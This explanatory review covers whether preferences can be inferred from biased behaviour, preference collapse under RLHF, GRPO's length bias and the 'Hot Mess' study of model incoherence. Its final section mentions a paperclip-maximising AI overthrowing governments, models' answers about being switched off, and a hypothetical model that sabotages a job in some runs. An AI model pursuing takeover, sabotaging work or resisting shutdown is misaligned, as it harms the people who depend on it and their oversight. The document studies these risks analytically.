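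Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion from an engineering perspective. Even if an AI system had a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, a perfectly accurate model of that table would only let it imitate the person. To do better than the person, the system would also need a model of the person's mistakes to determine which parts of the behaviour to discard. Greater predictive accuracy cannot produce such a model, because an accurate model predicts the mistakes along with everything else the person does.

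*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that every method that learns values from data, including those that use written principles, faces David Hume's problem that facts alone never entail what ought to be. It acknowledges that developers could assume a normative framework and use data only to fill in the details, but says that choosing the framework is itself a normative commitment. This is correct, but it does not show that the commitment is arbitrary. Developers can give reasons other than behavioural data for treating anchoring as a mistake.

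Evidence from inside a person's head might also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice stays in a poker hand against Bob. She may want to win and judge from the cards that she will, or she may want Bob to win and judge from his confidence that he will. Her action is the same in both cases, but her calculation is different. An observer who could read the calculation might tell the two cases apart, provided they knew which part represented the cards and which represented Bob. Identifying those parts in a human brain also requires interpretation.

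### Assumptions that make the inference possible

Evans and colleagues restrict the possible planners in advance. They simulate a person walking around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat, who may have false beliefs about which places are open and may discount the future hyperbolically. A "naive" discounter sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and gives in, while a "sophisticated" one foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. An algorithm works out which combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases would make the observed path likely.

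In one test, the person chose donuts twice and took the long route to the café once. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, while a model that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same paths, 54% thought the person preferred the café. With a sample this small, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so their answers are consistent with an even split and don't establish that people agreed with the algorithm.

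The researchers also asked 120 people to rate explanations for a single path. Participants rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive path and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated one. But they had already seen evidence that the person preferred the café, which made temptation a natural explanation. Another 71 participants, who had not seen that evidence, favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation, and so did the algorithm.

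The algorithm's success depends on two assumptions. First, the list of possible planners includes none that seeks out the worst option, which rules out the reversed splits from the start. Second, the researchers measure success against human judgments about the simulated person, and they say that finding another standard is a priority for later work.

If the observer knows how someone is irrational, the irrationality can reveal that person's preferences better than rational behaviour would. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight types of irrational planning, including optimism, short-sightedness and loss aversion. In small random environments, seven of the eight had at least one setting that revealed the reward better than perfect rationality did. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned well ahead merged in much the same way whatever speed they preferred,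 while short-sighted drivers tried to overtake if they liked speed and stayed in lane if they didn't. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead removed about half of the uncertainty about the reward, while watching one who planned seven steps ahead removed almost none.

This advantage requires a correct model of the bias. When the algorithm treated systematically biased people as rational but noisy, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to improve on that guess. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward to check the answer. Their findings therefore show that knowing the planner helps, but not how to discover it.

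Other researchers assume the reward and infer the bias. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies to notice or ignore traffic cones, ice and parked cars. Each driver earned 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for hitting a cone or 100 for hitting a parked car. Given these rewards, the algorithm could estimate the drivers' attentional biases. It estimated biases about cones more accurately than biases about parked cars, because the large penalty for hitting a car made drivers attend to cars despite their biases. With real people, researchers would need to justify the reward they assume, since a driver who hits cones may be inattentive or may not mind hitting them.

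Economists face the same choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that observed choices cannot identify people's rewards, beliefs and patience all at once. Researchers can recover rewards if they assume, among other things, that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Researchers can instead infer beliefs when the reward is obvious, as when a player who is serving wants only to win the game.

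Another option is to assume that mistakes fade with experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that an observer who knows only that a person's average loss shrinks towards zero can learn which action is best, but not how much the person values each alternative. They also prove that if the person picks options at rates that reflect their estimated values, and those estimates become accurate, the observer can recover the options' relative values from those rates. Neither assumption would fit Dana if the same lapse happened every week.

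### Testing people instead of watching them

Researchers can also intervene in what a person experiences. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) first proves a limit on passive observation. A user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and an observer sees the choices but not the results. Suppose two restaurants serve good meals 80% and 50% of the time, and a diner remembers 40% of bad meals as good. The diner will remember the restaurants as serving good meals 88% and 70% of the time. An unbiased diner with the same starting beliefs, choosing between restaurants that really do serve good meals at those rates, would make the same choices with the same probabilities, so no record of choices, however long, can distinguish the two diners. In simulations, classifiers trained on the choices were right half the time, no better than guessing.

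This theorem is narrower than Armstrong and Mindermann's because it concerns confusing a bias with the user's circumstances rather than with a preference. An observer who also saw the results could tell the two diners apart.

Biechy and colleagues then show that intervention can reveal confirmation bias, which makes people discount evidence against what they already believe. The observer makes one option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user loses faith in it, while a user with strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to separate the two types of user almost completely. The researchers say so many failures would be far too disruptive for real users.

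The test does not overturn the earlier result. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows how the person would respond to every intervention and still can't identify the reward. Biechy and colleagues succeed because they consider only two types of user, and both want the option that succeeds most often. Outside the simulation, someone may keep returning to a failing restaurant because they like the owner.

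Predicting choices more accurately does not separate biases from preferences either. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an AI agent that saw people's past choices predicted 74% of their later ones, compared with 71% for an agent that read people's written descriptions of their preferences. The advantage seemed greatest for people whose choices departed most from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. If those departures are mistakes, the more accurate agent also reproduces more of them.

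### What the theorem means for training

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies when nothing restricts the planner, but RLHF restricts it heavily. The Bradley-Terry formula is a planner that favours the higher-scoring answer. Once developers have fixed this formula, enough comparisons determine the scores up to a constant, which rules out the reversed and indifferent splits. The theorem therefore does not show that RLHF cannot learn useful rewards, nor does it estimate how often RLHF goes wrong. It does show that choices alone cannot justify treating whatever annotators systematically favour as what they want. If they favour longer answers, for example, the formula counts length as part of the reward.

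Developers can replace this assumption with a more detailed one. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a factor β to the formula:

P(X preferred to Y) = σ(β(r(X) − r(Y)))

When β is close to zero, the formula predicts an even split regardless of the scores, so the comparison has little effect on training. An AI judge estimates the probability that each choice reflects a cognitive bias, and a high probability lowers β. With illustrative settings, an estimate of 0.9 gives a β of about 0.02, and an estimate of 0.1 gives about 0.98.

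Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to trigger biases. One such bias leads people to think that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The researchers simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Models trained with the adjustment chose biased answers less often than models trained without it.

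The method relies on outside information about which answers are biased. The first collection came with correct answers, and the second with a measure of bias. On the second, the AI judge consistently gave reversed verdicts for some types of bias, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each type to identify the affected types and flip the verdicts. A few labels were enough to fix this small, practical version of the problem of reversed signs.

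Labels like these are easy to defend when the laws of probability determine the answer. Christiano likewise thinks simple models of human error work well enough in narrow tasks such as driving between two points, but probably not in designing a city or running a company. Annotators who compare two pieces of career advice may disagree about how much risk is sensible. An AI judge that flags the cautious choice as biased then applies a view about risk that the annotators may not share.

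## Preference collapse in training from human feedback

Even if a reward model's scores match people's choices exactly, using those scores to adjust the language model in RLHF can distort the proportions in which people prefer different answers. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, attribute this distortion to an "inherent algorithmic bias". In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the trained model almost never gives the answer that a minority prefers. Their mathematics is correct, but it establishes a bias only relative to a particular target, and developers may have good reasons to choose a different one.

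### The distribution that RLHF aims for

A language model gives each possible answer y a probability π(y), and its reply is a random draw from those probabilities. RLHF looks for the probabilities that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference model's probabilities, π_ref. The coefficient β sets the strength of this penalty (it is unrelated to the β that Horter and colleagues use for an annotator's rationality). Since r(y) equals β ln e^(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

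−β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β))]

Dividing π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) by its total over all answers, Z, turns it into a probability distribution and changes the objective only by a constant. The objective is then −β times the KL divergence between π and that distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible policy is

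π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Xiao and colleagues compare this known result with a different target, which they call preference matching:

π_PM(y) = e^(r(y)) / Σ e^(r(y′))

With only two answers, the Bradley-Terry formula makes this target equal to the shares of people who prefer each one. Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, and 70% of people prefer the reply "coffee" while 30% prefer "tea". The odds of coffee over tea are 70/30, or about 2.33. RLHF raises these odds to the power 1/β and multiplies the result by the reference model's odds.

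| Reference model (coffee/tea) | β | After RLHF (coffee/tea) | Preference matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 70/30 | 70/30 |
| 50/50 | 0.5 | 84/16 | 70/30 |
| 50/50 | 0.1 | 99.98/0.02 | 70/30 |
| 90/10 | 1 | 95/5 | 70/30 |
| 10/90 | 1 | 21/79 | 70/30 |

The mismatch has two causes. A β below 1 exaggerates the majority's preference, and an uneven reference model shifts the result towards answers it already made more likely. In the last row this shift works against the majority, whose preferred answer appears only 21% of the time, so the formula doesn't always disadvantage minorities.

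It also never removes an answer completely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too, and concludes that collapse to a single answer is impossible. But at a β of 0.1, the model would still suggest tea only about once in 4,800 replies. Values this low are used in practice. *PrAg-PO* (2026), which trains models on mathematics, describes a β of 0.04 as "substantially larger" than its usual setting, although β values for different kinds of reward are not directly comparable.

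A perfect reward model would not prevent the mismatch. Earlier researchers had blamed skewed outputs on overfitted reward models, or on representing many people's preferences with a single reward. Xiao and colleagues show that a developer could fix both problems and still end up with 95/5 instead of 70/30. Stopping training early reduces the distortion, but training still moves the model toward the wrong split if the goal is 70/30.

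### A bonus for rare answers

To reach the matching target, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus of −ln π(y), which is larger for less probable answers. At 70/30, the bonus is 0.36 for coffee and 1.20 for tea. The difference, 0.85, exactly offsets coffee's advantage in reward, ln(70/30), so shifting probability toward either answer would not raise the expected sum of reward and bonus. The expected bonus is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is.

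They also prove that −ln π is essentially the only choice of bonus. If the maximum must equal the matching target whatever the rewards are, an unknown bonus R(π) has to satisfy the differential equation πR″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0. Every solution is −ln π plus terms that do not affect the optimum. Replacing the KL divergence with other divergences from the same broad family doesn't remove the mismatch.

Xiao and colleagues point out that the new bonus amounts to a KL penalty with β set to 1 and a reference model that gives every possible reply the same probability. Their complaint is therefore with the reference model and β that developers use, not with KL regularisation itself.

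A uniform reference creates a problem because almost all strings of text are nonsense. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and one of the models in the experiments has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens. That allows about 10^47 different ten-token replies. Even if each nonsensical reply scored 50 points below a sensible one, the nonsensical replies together would be about 10^25 times as likely as the sensible one. When the researchers trained models with the plain bonus, some of the text was unnatural, including a reply that repeated the word "thank" many times. They also measured perplexity, which is generally low for natural text. For the smaller of their two models, it was 2,344 with the plain bonus, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF.

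Xiao and colleagues therefore tested a conditional version that applies the new bonus only where the reference model's probability is above a threshold, α, and keeps the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. This brings back some dependence on the reference model. If that model gives a minority's preferred answer a very low probability, the answer can fall below the threshold, where the matching guarantee doesn't apply. They acknowledge that using a threshold to decide which text is natural is somewhat arbitrary.

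### What the experiments measured

The researchers trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, on 112,000 examples from a public collection of human comparisons. For each test prompt, they generated two replies and measured the KL divergence between how the language model split its probability between them and how the reward model split its preference. They then averaged this divergence across prompts.

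With the conditional method, the divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama (about 29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT (about 41%). The abstract presents these reductions as better "alignment with human preferences" without naming the metric. The metric measures agreement with the reward model, and no people judged the trained models' replies, so the reductions show better agreement with people only to the extent that the reward model is accurate.

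The two headline results also come from different settings. The Llama figure uses a β of 1, the value the theory requires, and the best improvement for Llama at a β of 0.1 was 13%. The OPT figure uses a β of 0.1, and the best improvement at a β of 1 was about 24%. In these experiments the researchers divide the learned reward by β before matching it, so changing β also changes the target. At a β of 0.1, a learned preference of 70/30 becomes a target of 99.98/0.02, the kind of result the method was supposed to prevent. The researchers defend the rescaling by arguing that a learned reward may be badly calibrated and that dividing it by β may bring it closer to the true reward. This is possible, but confirming it would require data on people's actual preferences.

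Reply length is a more ordinary problem. In the main comparisons, average length rose from 108 to 254 tokens for Llama and from 110 to 229 for OPT. Length affects a reply's probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of one half, a reply that is ten tokens longer is 1,024 times less probable, whatever opinion it expresses. Xiao and colleagues found that the reference model usually split its probability between two replies close to 0/100 or 100/0, and they suggest differences in length as a possible reason.

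If so, much of the apparent collapse may have little to do with minority opinions. A method that made most replies about equally long could lower the divergence without changing how often the model recommends tea. The experiment needed to control for length, for example by comparing only replies of equal length, or to count the opinions that the replies express. This weakness does not depend on the researchers' use of the word "bias".

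The evidence on diversity is mixed too. The bonus is supposed to spread probability more widely, but measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 for Llama and from 1.85 to 1.71 for OPT. The researchers suggest that the threshold concentrates probability on likely replies. The figures are so small that they are probably per-token averages, in which case the full replies, which are longer, could still be more varied.

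### Whether an assistant should match people's preferences

The proof shows that the RLHF optimum differs from the preference matching distribution, but not that an assistant ought to reproduce that distribution or that doing so would be fair. Xiao and colleagues warn that a model that fails to match human preferences could make unfair suggestions, but that conclusion depends on a standard of fairness, which they do not state.

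Matching annotators' preferences is the wrong target for some factual questions. Suppose 51% of annotators prefer the correct answer, and 49% prefer a wrong answer that sounds better. A model that matches these preferences gives the wrong answer 49% of the time. Now suppose the reference model has learned enough from its training text to give the correct answer 90% of the time. Training it with standard RLHF and a β of 1 would produce a model that gives the wrong answer about 10% of the time. Under the matching standard, the reference model's influence counts as bias, even though here it reflects knowledge of the correct answer.

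With an even reference, sharpening reduces errors only when most annotators prefer the correct answer. At a β of 0.1, standard RLHF would reduce the share of wrong answers from 49% to 40%, but if 51% of annotators had preferred the wrong answer, it would have raised that share from 51% to 60%. Matching preserves the minority's errors even when nearly everyone agrees. *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* uses questions with objectively correct answers as its example of heavily skewed preferences. If 99% of people prefer the correct answer to such a question, a matching model still gets it wrong 1% of the time.

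Xiao and colleagues anticipate this objection, saying that matching is needed only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinions or preferences. The limit is sensible, but their training objective does not implement it. The threshold separates probable from improbable text rather than opinion from fact, and the sample prompts in their appendix include questions about which film won an Academy Award and why birds migrate.

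The drink suggestion falls within their limit because neither drink is correct. Suppose the assistant knows nothing about the user and can name only one drink.

| Rule | Coffee drinkers who get their choice | Tea drinkers who get their choice | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always suggest coffee | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Match preferences (70/30) | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Choose at random (50/50) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

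Always suggesting coffee satisfies the most people, while choosing at random gives both groups the same chance of being offered the drink they prefer. Preference matching does neither, although it might appeal to someone who thinks suggestions should be proportional to support, as seats in a parliament are. Asking the user, or mentioning both drinks, would be better than all three rules. The model could also give this one type of reply every time without neglecting anyone.

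Even if a model matches people's preferences over replies, it may not match their preferences over the opinions in those replies, because the same opinion can be expressed in many ways. Suppose people are evenly split between coffee and tea, and the model has nine equally good ways to suggest coffee but only one to suggest tea. All ten replies have the same reward, so preference matching gives each a probability of 10%, and the model suggests coffee 90% of the time.

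Preference matching suits some purposes well. A researcher who wants a model to imitate survey respondents needs its answers to vary as people's answers do. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, which needs to know whether customers are split 90/10 or 20/80. The estimand in this case is the share of customers who prefer each dish. But the chain would want the model to state that share in a single reply rather than recommend the vegan dish in 90% of conversations.

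*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) also says that RLHF "vastly overrepresents" the majority, but gives reasons for concern that do not depend on fairness to groups. When people have no strong preference between two synonyms, their choices are close to random, and a model that always picks the same one loses some useful variety. A sharpened model may also do worse on hard problems that take several different attempts, and may be too confident in almost everything it writes.

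### How later work describes the result

Others have made stronger claims about the 2024 result than its evidence supports. The University of Pennsylvania, where several of the researchers work, says in a notice that training with human feedback often marginalises minority viewpoints, and presents the new method as a step towards fairness. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, credit Xiao and colleagues with showing that collapse disproportionately affects underrepresented groups. The 2024 experiments contain no data on groups. A minority preference in them is just the answer that fewer people chose, and those people may have nothing else in common.

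Later papers also disagree about the role of the KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues attribute the bias to it, yet they also show that without regularisation, a 51/49 preference leads the model to give the majority's answer every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore attributes collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and treats the KL penalty as only counteracting it. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise finds that diversity keeps declining without the penalty. With the penalty, a capable base model keeps some of its diversity but fits the training data less accurately. Raheja and Pochhi attribute collapse to overly strong KL penalties in their introduction and to missing ones later in the paper.

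The formula for the optimum resolves most of this disagreement. Maximising reward pushes the model towards one answer, and a larger β weakens that push by strengthening the penalty, which pulls the model towards the reference model. A stronger penalty therefore preserves whatever variety the reference model has, and if that model already gives one answer 99% of the time, the penalty preserves that imbalance. The formula also assumes that the language model can represent any distribution, which may not hold in real training. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when a model cannot represent the ideal distribution, a small β tends to drive it towards a narrow set of valid answers.

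Some researchers treat the same optimum as a success. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) assumes that the reward accurately measures how acceptable each answer is, and describes RLHF as a "tilt" towards more acceptable outputs. Under that assumption, the trained model is at least as likely as the original to reach any given level of acceptability. Developers can accept this mathematics and still disagree about the departure from people's proportions, which is the purpose of the training if they want good answers and an error if they want a representative sample of opinion.

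*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025), written by three of the original researchers and two new co-authors, states that RLHF satisfies preference matching. "RLHF" in this paper mostly means the training of the reward model, not the later adjustment of the language model, which explains the apparent contradiction with the 2024 paper. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes reward-model training as an attempt to approximate the share of a population that prefers each answer, so the reward model can match people's preferences even if the language model trained on it does not.

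The 2025 paper also introduces a standard called group preference matching, to ensure fairness across subgroups, and shows that RLHF fails it. This supports the view that matching the overall proportions and treating groups fairly are different goals. Some of the paper's other standards come from voting theory and favour the majority, for example by requiring that an answer come first if it beats every other answer in head-to-head votes. One way to meet these standards is to replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict. A 51/49 split and a 99/1 split then produce the same training label, which discards the proportions that preference matching needs.

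*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) locates the unfairness in the reward model, where averaging lets the majority's preferences dominate. Unlike the 2024 paper, it states a standard of fairness, that training should preserve the distinct preferences of different groups, and it reports results for each group separately. In a controlled setting, learning from each group's preferences separately reduced the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points and raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9%. This is direct evidence about group fairness, but Xiao and colleagues analysed a different fault, since they assumed a perfect reward model.

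### A length bias that is not a preference

In other cases, researchers largely agree on what the training should compute, and "bias" has its ordinary statistical meaning. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a popular method for training models on problems with checkable answers. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program marks each one right or wrong. Answers that score above the group's average get a positive training signal, and those below it get a negative one. The original version divides this signal by the number of tokens in the answer.

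This division makes training discourage long wrong answers less than short ones. If two wrong answers both receive a signal of −1, each token in a 100-token answer receives −0.01, but each token in a 1,000-token answer receives only −0.001. Training also encourages short right answers more than long ones. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) explains that on hard questions, where most answers are wrong, the division pushes the model towards longer answers. Someone who saw only the trained model might think it had learned that people like long answers, although no person had compared any answers and the marking program ignored length.

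Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified GRPO's division by answer length as a source of bias in the gradient estimate. The estimand is the direction that would most increase the average reward, and dividing by length makes the estimate wrong on average, however many answers are collected. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of answers, which distorts the weighting of questions. If one answer in eight is right, the standard deviation is 0.33, and if four are right it is 0.5, so the first question gets about one and a half times the weight for the same difference in reward.

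Their remedy, Dr. GRPO, leaves out both divisions. When they used it to train a small model on mathematics problems, the model's wrong answers were much shorter than under standard GRPO. This experiment tests the effect of the divisions directly, so it is better evidence than a comparison of lengths under GRPO alone. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong answers were longer than right ones under GRPO, but hard questions could produce that pattern, since they tend to require more work and lead to more mistakes. The divisions don't explain all of the growth in length, because answers still grew longer as the reward rose under both methods.

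A known bias in the training method does not invalidate every result obtained with it. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training only on right answers with training only on wrong answers. The length bias could easily have distorted this comparison, but the paper repeated it with the corrected method and found the same trends.

*λ-GRPO* (2025) uses "length bias" differently, to mean a model's tendency to write more than a question requires, and says that Dr. GRPO only partially reduces it. This does not mean that Liu and colleagues' correction failed, because an unbiased gradient will still lead to longer answers if longer reasoning produces more right ones. Where people's comparisons supply the reward, a reward model that has learned to favour length will also lead to longer answers, and correcting the gradient will only make training follow that reward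 more closely.

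## Bias and variance as measures of misalignment

Bias and variance can describe a finished model's answers as well as the gradient estimates developers use to train it. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits models' errors into bias and variance to predict how more capable AI systems will fail. It links bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and variance to "incoherence", meaning behaviour that serves no consistent goal. The split is standard statistics, but the link to goals needs separate evidence, which most of the study's tasks can't provide.

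### The hot mess theory

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned the assumption that a powerful AI would be "supercoherent", meaning that everything it did would serve one goal. In a familiar story about AI risk, the owner of a paperclip company tells a powerful AI to maximise production, and it overthrows governments and covers the Earth with factories. This could happen only if the AI were supercoherent. People are intelligent, but their behaviour is often inconsistent and self-defeating, and their objectives change. Sohl-Dickstein proposed that behaviour tends to become less coherent as intelligence increases.

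The evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four listed 60 machine learning models, organisms, well-known people and institutions, five ranked the 60 by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked high for intelligence tended to rank low for coherence. This shows what a few people believe about the two qualities. The survey also covered how well a single fixed goal would explain each entity's behaviour. Such a goal would explain a thermostat's behaviour better than a government's, although a government can do far more damage.

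### How error-incoherence works

Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, wanted to measure models' behaviour directly. In summer 2025, as part of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, they tested reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. These were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all leading models at the time, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. The models answered multiple-choice questions about graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), fixed problems in real software (SWE-bench), and answered safety questions on subjects such as being switched off. The team also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

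In most of these tests, the researchers gave one fixed model the same task at least 30 times and compared the results with a target, such as the correct option. The total error splits into bias² and variance, as mean squared error does, with the bias measured from the model's average answer to the target. The main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

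For a set of questions, the measure is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. A value of 0 means the model makes the same error every time. A value of 1 means its average answer is right and all of its error comes from variance.

The ratio can rise while a model improves in every respect, as this invented example shows.

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
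|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Better model | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Better model, average of 4 runs | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Better model, average of 16 runs | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.20 |

The better model's answers are less biased and less scattered than the older model's, but its error-incoherence is more than three times as high because bias fell faster than variance. A rise in error-incoherence therefore doesn't mean that a model has become more erratic.

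Averaging independent runs divides the variance by the number of runs and leaves the bias unchanged, as in the last two rows. The researchers confirmed this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaging them in groups of up to 32. They note that averaging is often impractical for an agent that acts in the world, because it can't undo its actions and try again.

Statisticians usually define a model's bias and variance over repeated training on fresh data. Hägele and colleagues instead measure them on models that are already trained, so the randomness comes from how the model samples its words and, for GPQA and MMLU, from which example questions precede the one it has to answer. Suppose an unlucky training run produces a model that always gives the wrong boiling point for ethanol, and retraining would probably remove the error. Under the usual definition, the error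 would count mostly as variance. Hägele and colleagues count it as bias because this model repeats it every time. Their choice suits users, who deal with one finished model, but it counts some accidents of training as systematic errors.

### What the ratio measures

On SWE-bench, automatic tests check the model's code after each attempt to fix a software problem, and the target is to pass them all. For a single test, the error-incoherence equals the pass rate. If the code passes the test in 80% of runs, the squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the error-incoherence is 0.16/0.20 = 0.80. If it passes in 20% of runs, the squared bias is 0.64, the variance is again 0.16, and the error-incoherence is 0.16/0.80 = 0.20.

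Now suppose the code passes one test in 80% of runs and never passes a second. The combined ratio is only 0.16/1.20, or about 0.13, because most of the failures are on the second test. If all tests have equal weight, error-incoherence is the chance that a new run would pass a test that an earlier run failed. This is useful to know, but it does not involve goals.

For the multiple-choice tasks, the main measure uses logarithms of probabilities instead of squared distances. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) re-examined this measure and found that when each run gives a single answer, the "average" answer is almost exactly the most common one. If that answer is correct, the bias vanishes and all of the error counts as variance, no matter how rarely the model errs. The next table compares the two measures for a model that alternates between the correct answer and one particular wrong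 answer.

| Runs with the correct answer | Runs with the same wrong answer | Ratio from logarithms | Ratio from squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 40% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |

In each row, all the wrong answers are identical, yet in the first two rows the errors count as completely incoherent under the logarithmic measure. The same would happen if a model did a job honestly in 90% of runs and sabotaged it in the same way in the other 10%. Its error-incoherence would be 1.00 under the logarithmic measure, or 0.90 with squared distances, even though every failure served the same purpose. A high error-incoherence therefore does not show that a model's failures have no common direction.

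This peculiarity applies most directly to Qwen3, which named one letter in each run. The main GPQA results for the other models come from a format in which the model gives a probability for every option. Hägele and colleagues also report the same general trends with squared distances. The peculiarity therefore affects the ratio's size and meaning more than whether the ratio rises.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

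The most consistent finding is that error-incoherence rises as models reason for longer. The researchers sorted questions by a model's average reasoning length, divided them into equal groups and calculated each group's error-incoherence. On GPQA, it rose with length for every model. On SWE-bench, where the researchers measured length in actions, o3-mini started with the lowest error-incoherence and had the steepest rise. Reasoning length also predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

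The paper's abstract says that this holds across all tasks and frontier models, but the evidence from the safety questions is weaker. For the multiple-choice versions, the researchers left out question sets that showed no noticeable trend, so the remaining sets can't show how common the trend is. The open-ended versions have no fixed target from which to measure bias, so the researchers converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured only how much they varied. With a few exceptions, the answers varied more when the reasoning was longer. In one example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected in almost every run, but the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the data.

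Difficulty is an obvious alternative explanation, since models reason for longer about harder questions and get more of them wrong. Critics raised this on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. One commenter argued that harder tasks cause more mistakes, but that there is no reason to expect them to make models deliberately pursue a wrong goal more often, so the share of error from variance would have to rise.

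The paper has a partial answer to this objection. For each question, the researchers split the runs at the median length. The longer runs had substantially higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same in both groups. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this, because each comparison is between runs on the same question.

Another critic on the forum suggested an explanation that this control doesn't rule out. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two options look plausible, while a long argument can make more of them look plausible. Longer runs would then give more varied answers no matter who did the reasoning, so the result might reflect the questions rather than the models.

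The researchers also did not decide which runs would be long. A run may become long because the model met an obstacle that also makes its answer unpredictable. Their closest test of cause and effect used reasoning budgets, settings that let a model reason for longer. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The study therefore supports the claim that longer runs have less consistent errors, but not the claim that making a model reason for longer makes its errors less consistent. The problem is mistaking correlation for cause, and it does not come from the word "bias".

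The measures of bias and variance have some estimator bias. The researchers knew of no unbiased estimator for them, so they checked that the overall values stabilized at about 30 answers per question. The comparison of long and short runs had only about 15 answers in each half. But because the halves were the same size, any estimator bias should be similar in both and probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

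### Larger models

The results on model size are mixed. On MMLU, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the researchers call the second trend noisy. Gemma3 models showed a similar pattern, but the errors of larger Llama3 models were not less consistent on the hardest questions.

The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, calls this selective because in most of the experiments the ratio stayed the same or fell as models grew. For Gemma3, it fell in four of the five groups of questions. One of the researchers replied that incoherence clearly rises with size or intelligence in two of their three kinds of evidence. Those two are the 2023 survey and the imitation of an optimiser, but neither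 measures whether a model repeats its errors when it retries a task.

The imitation experiment used models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Each model's task was to reach the lowest point of a function, taking 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models finished closer to the lowest point, and bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

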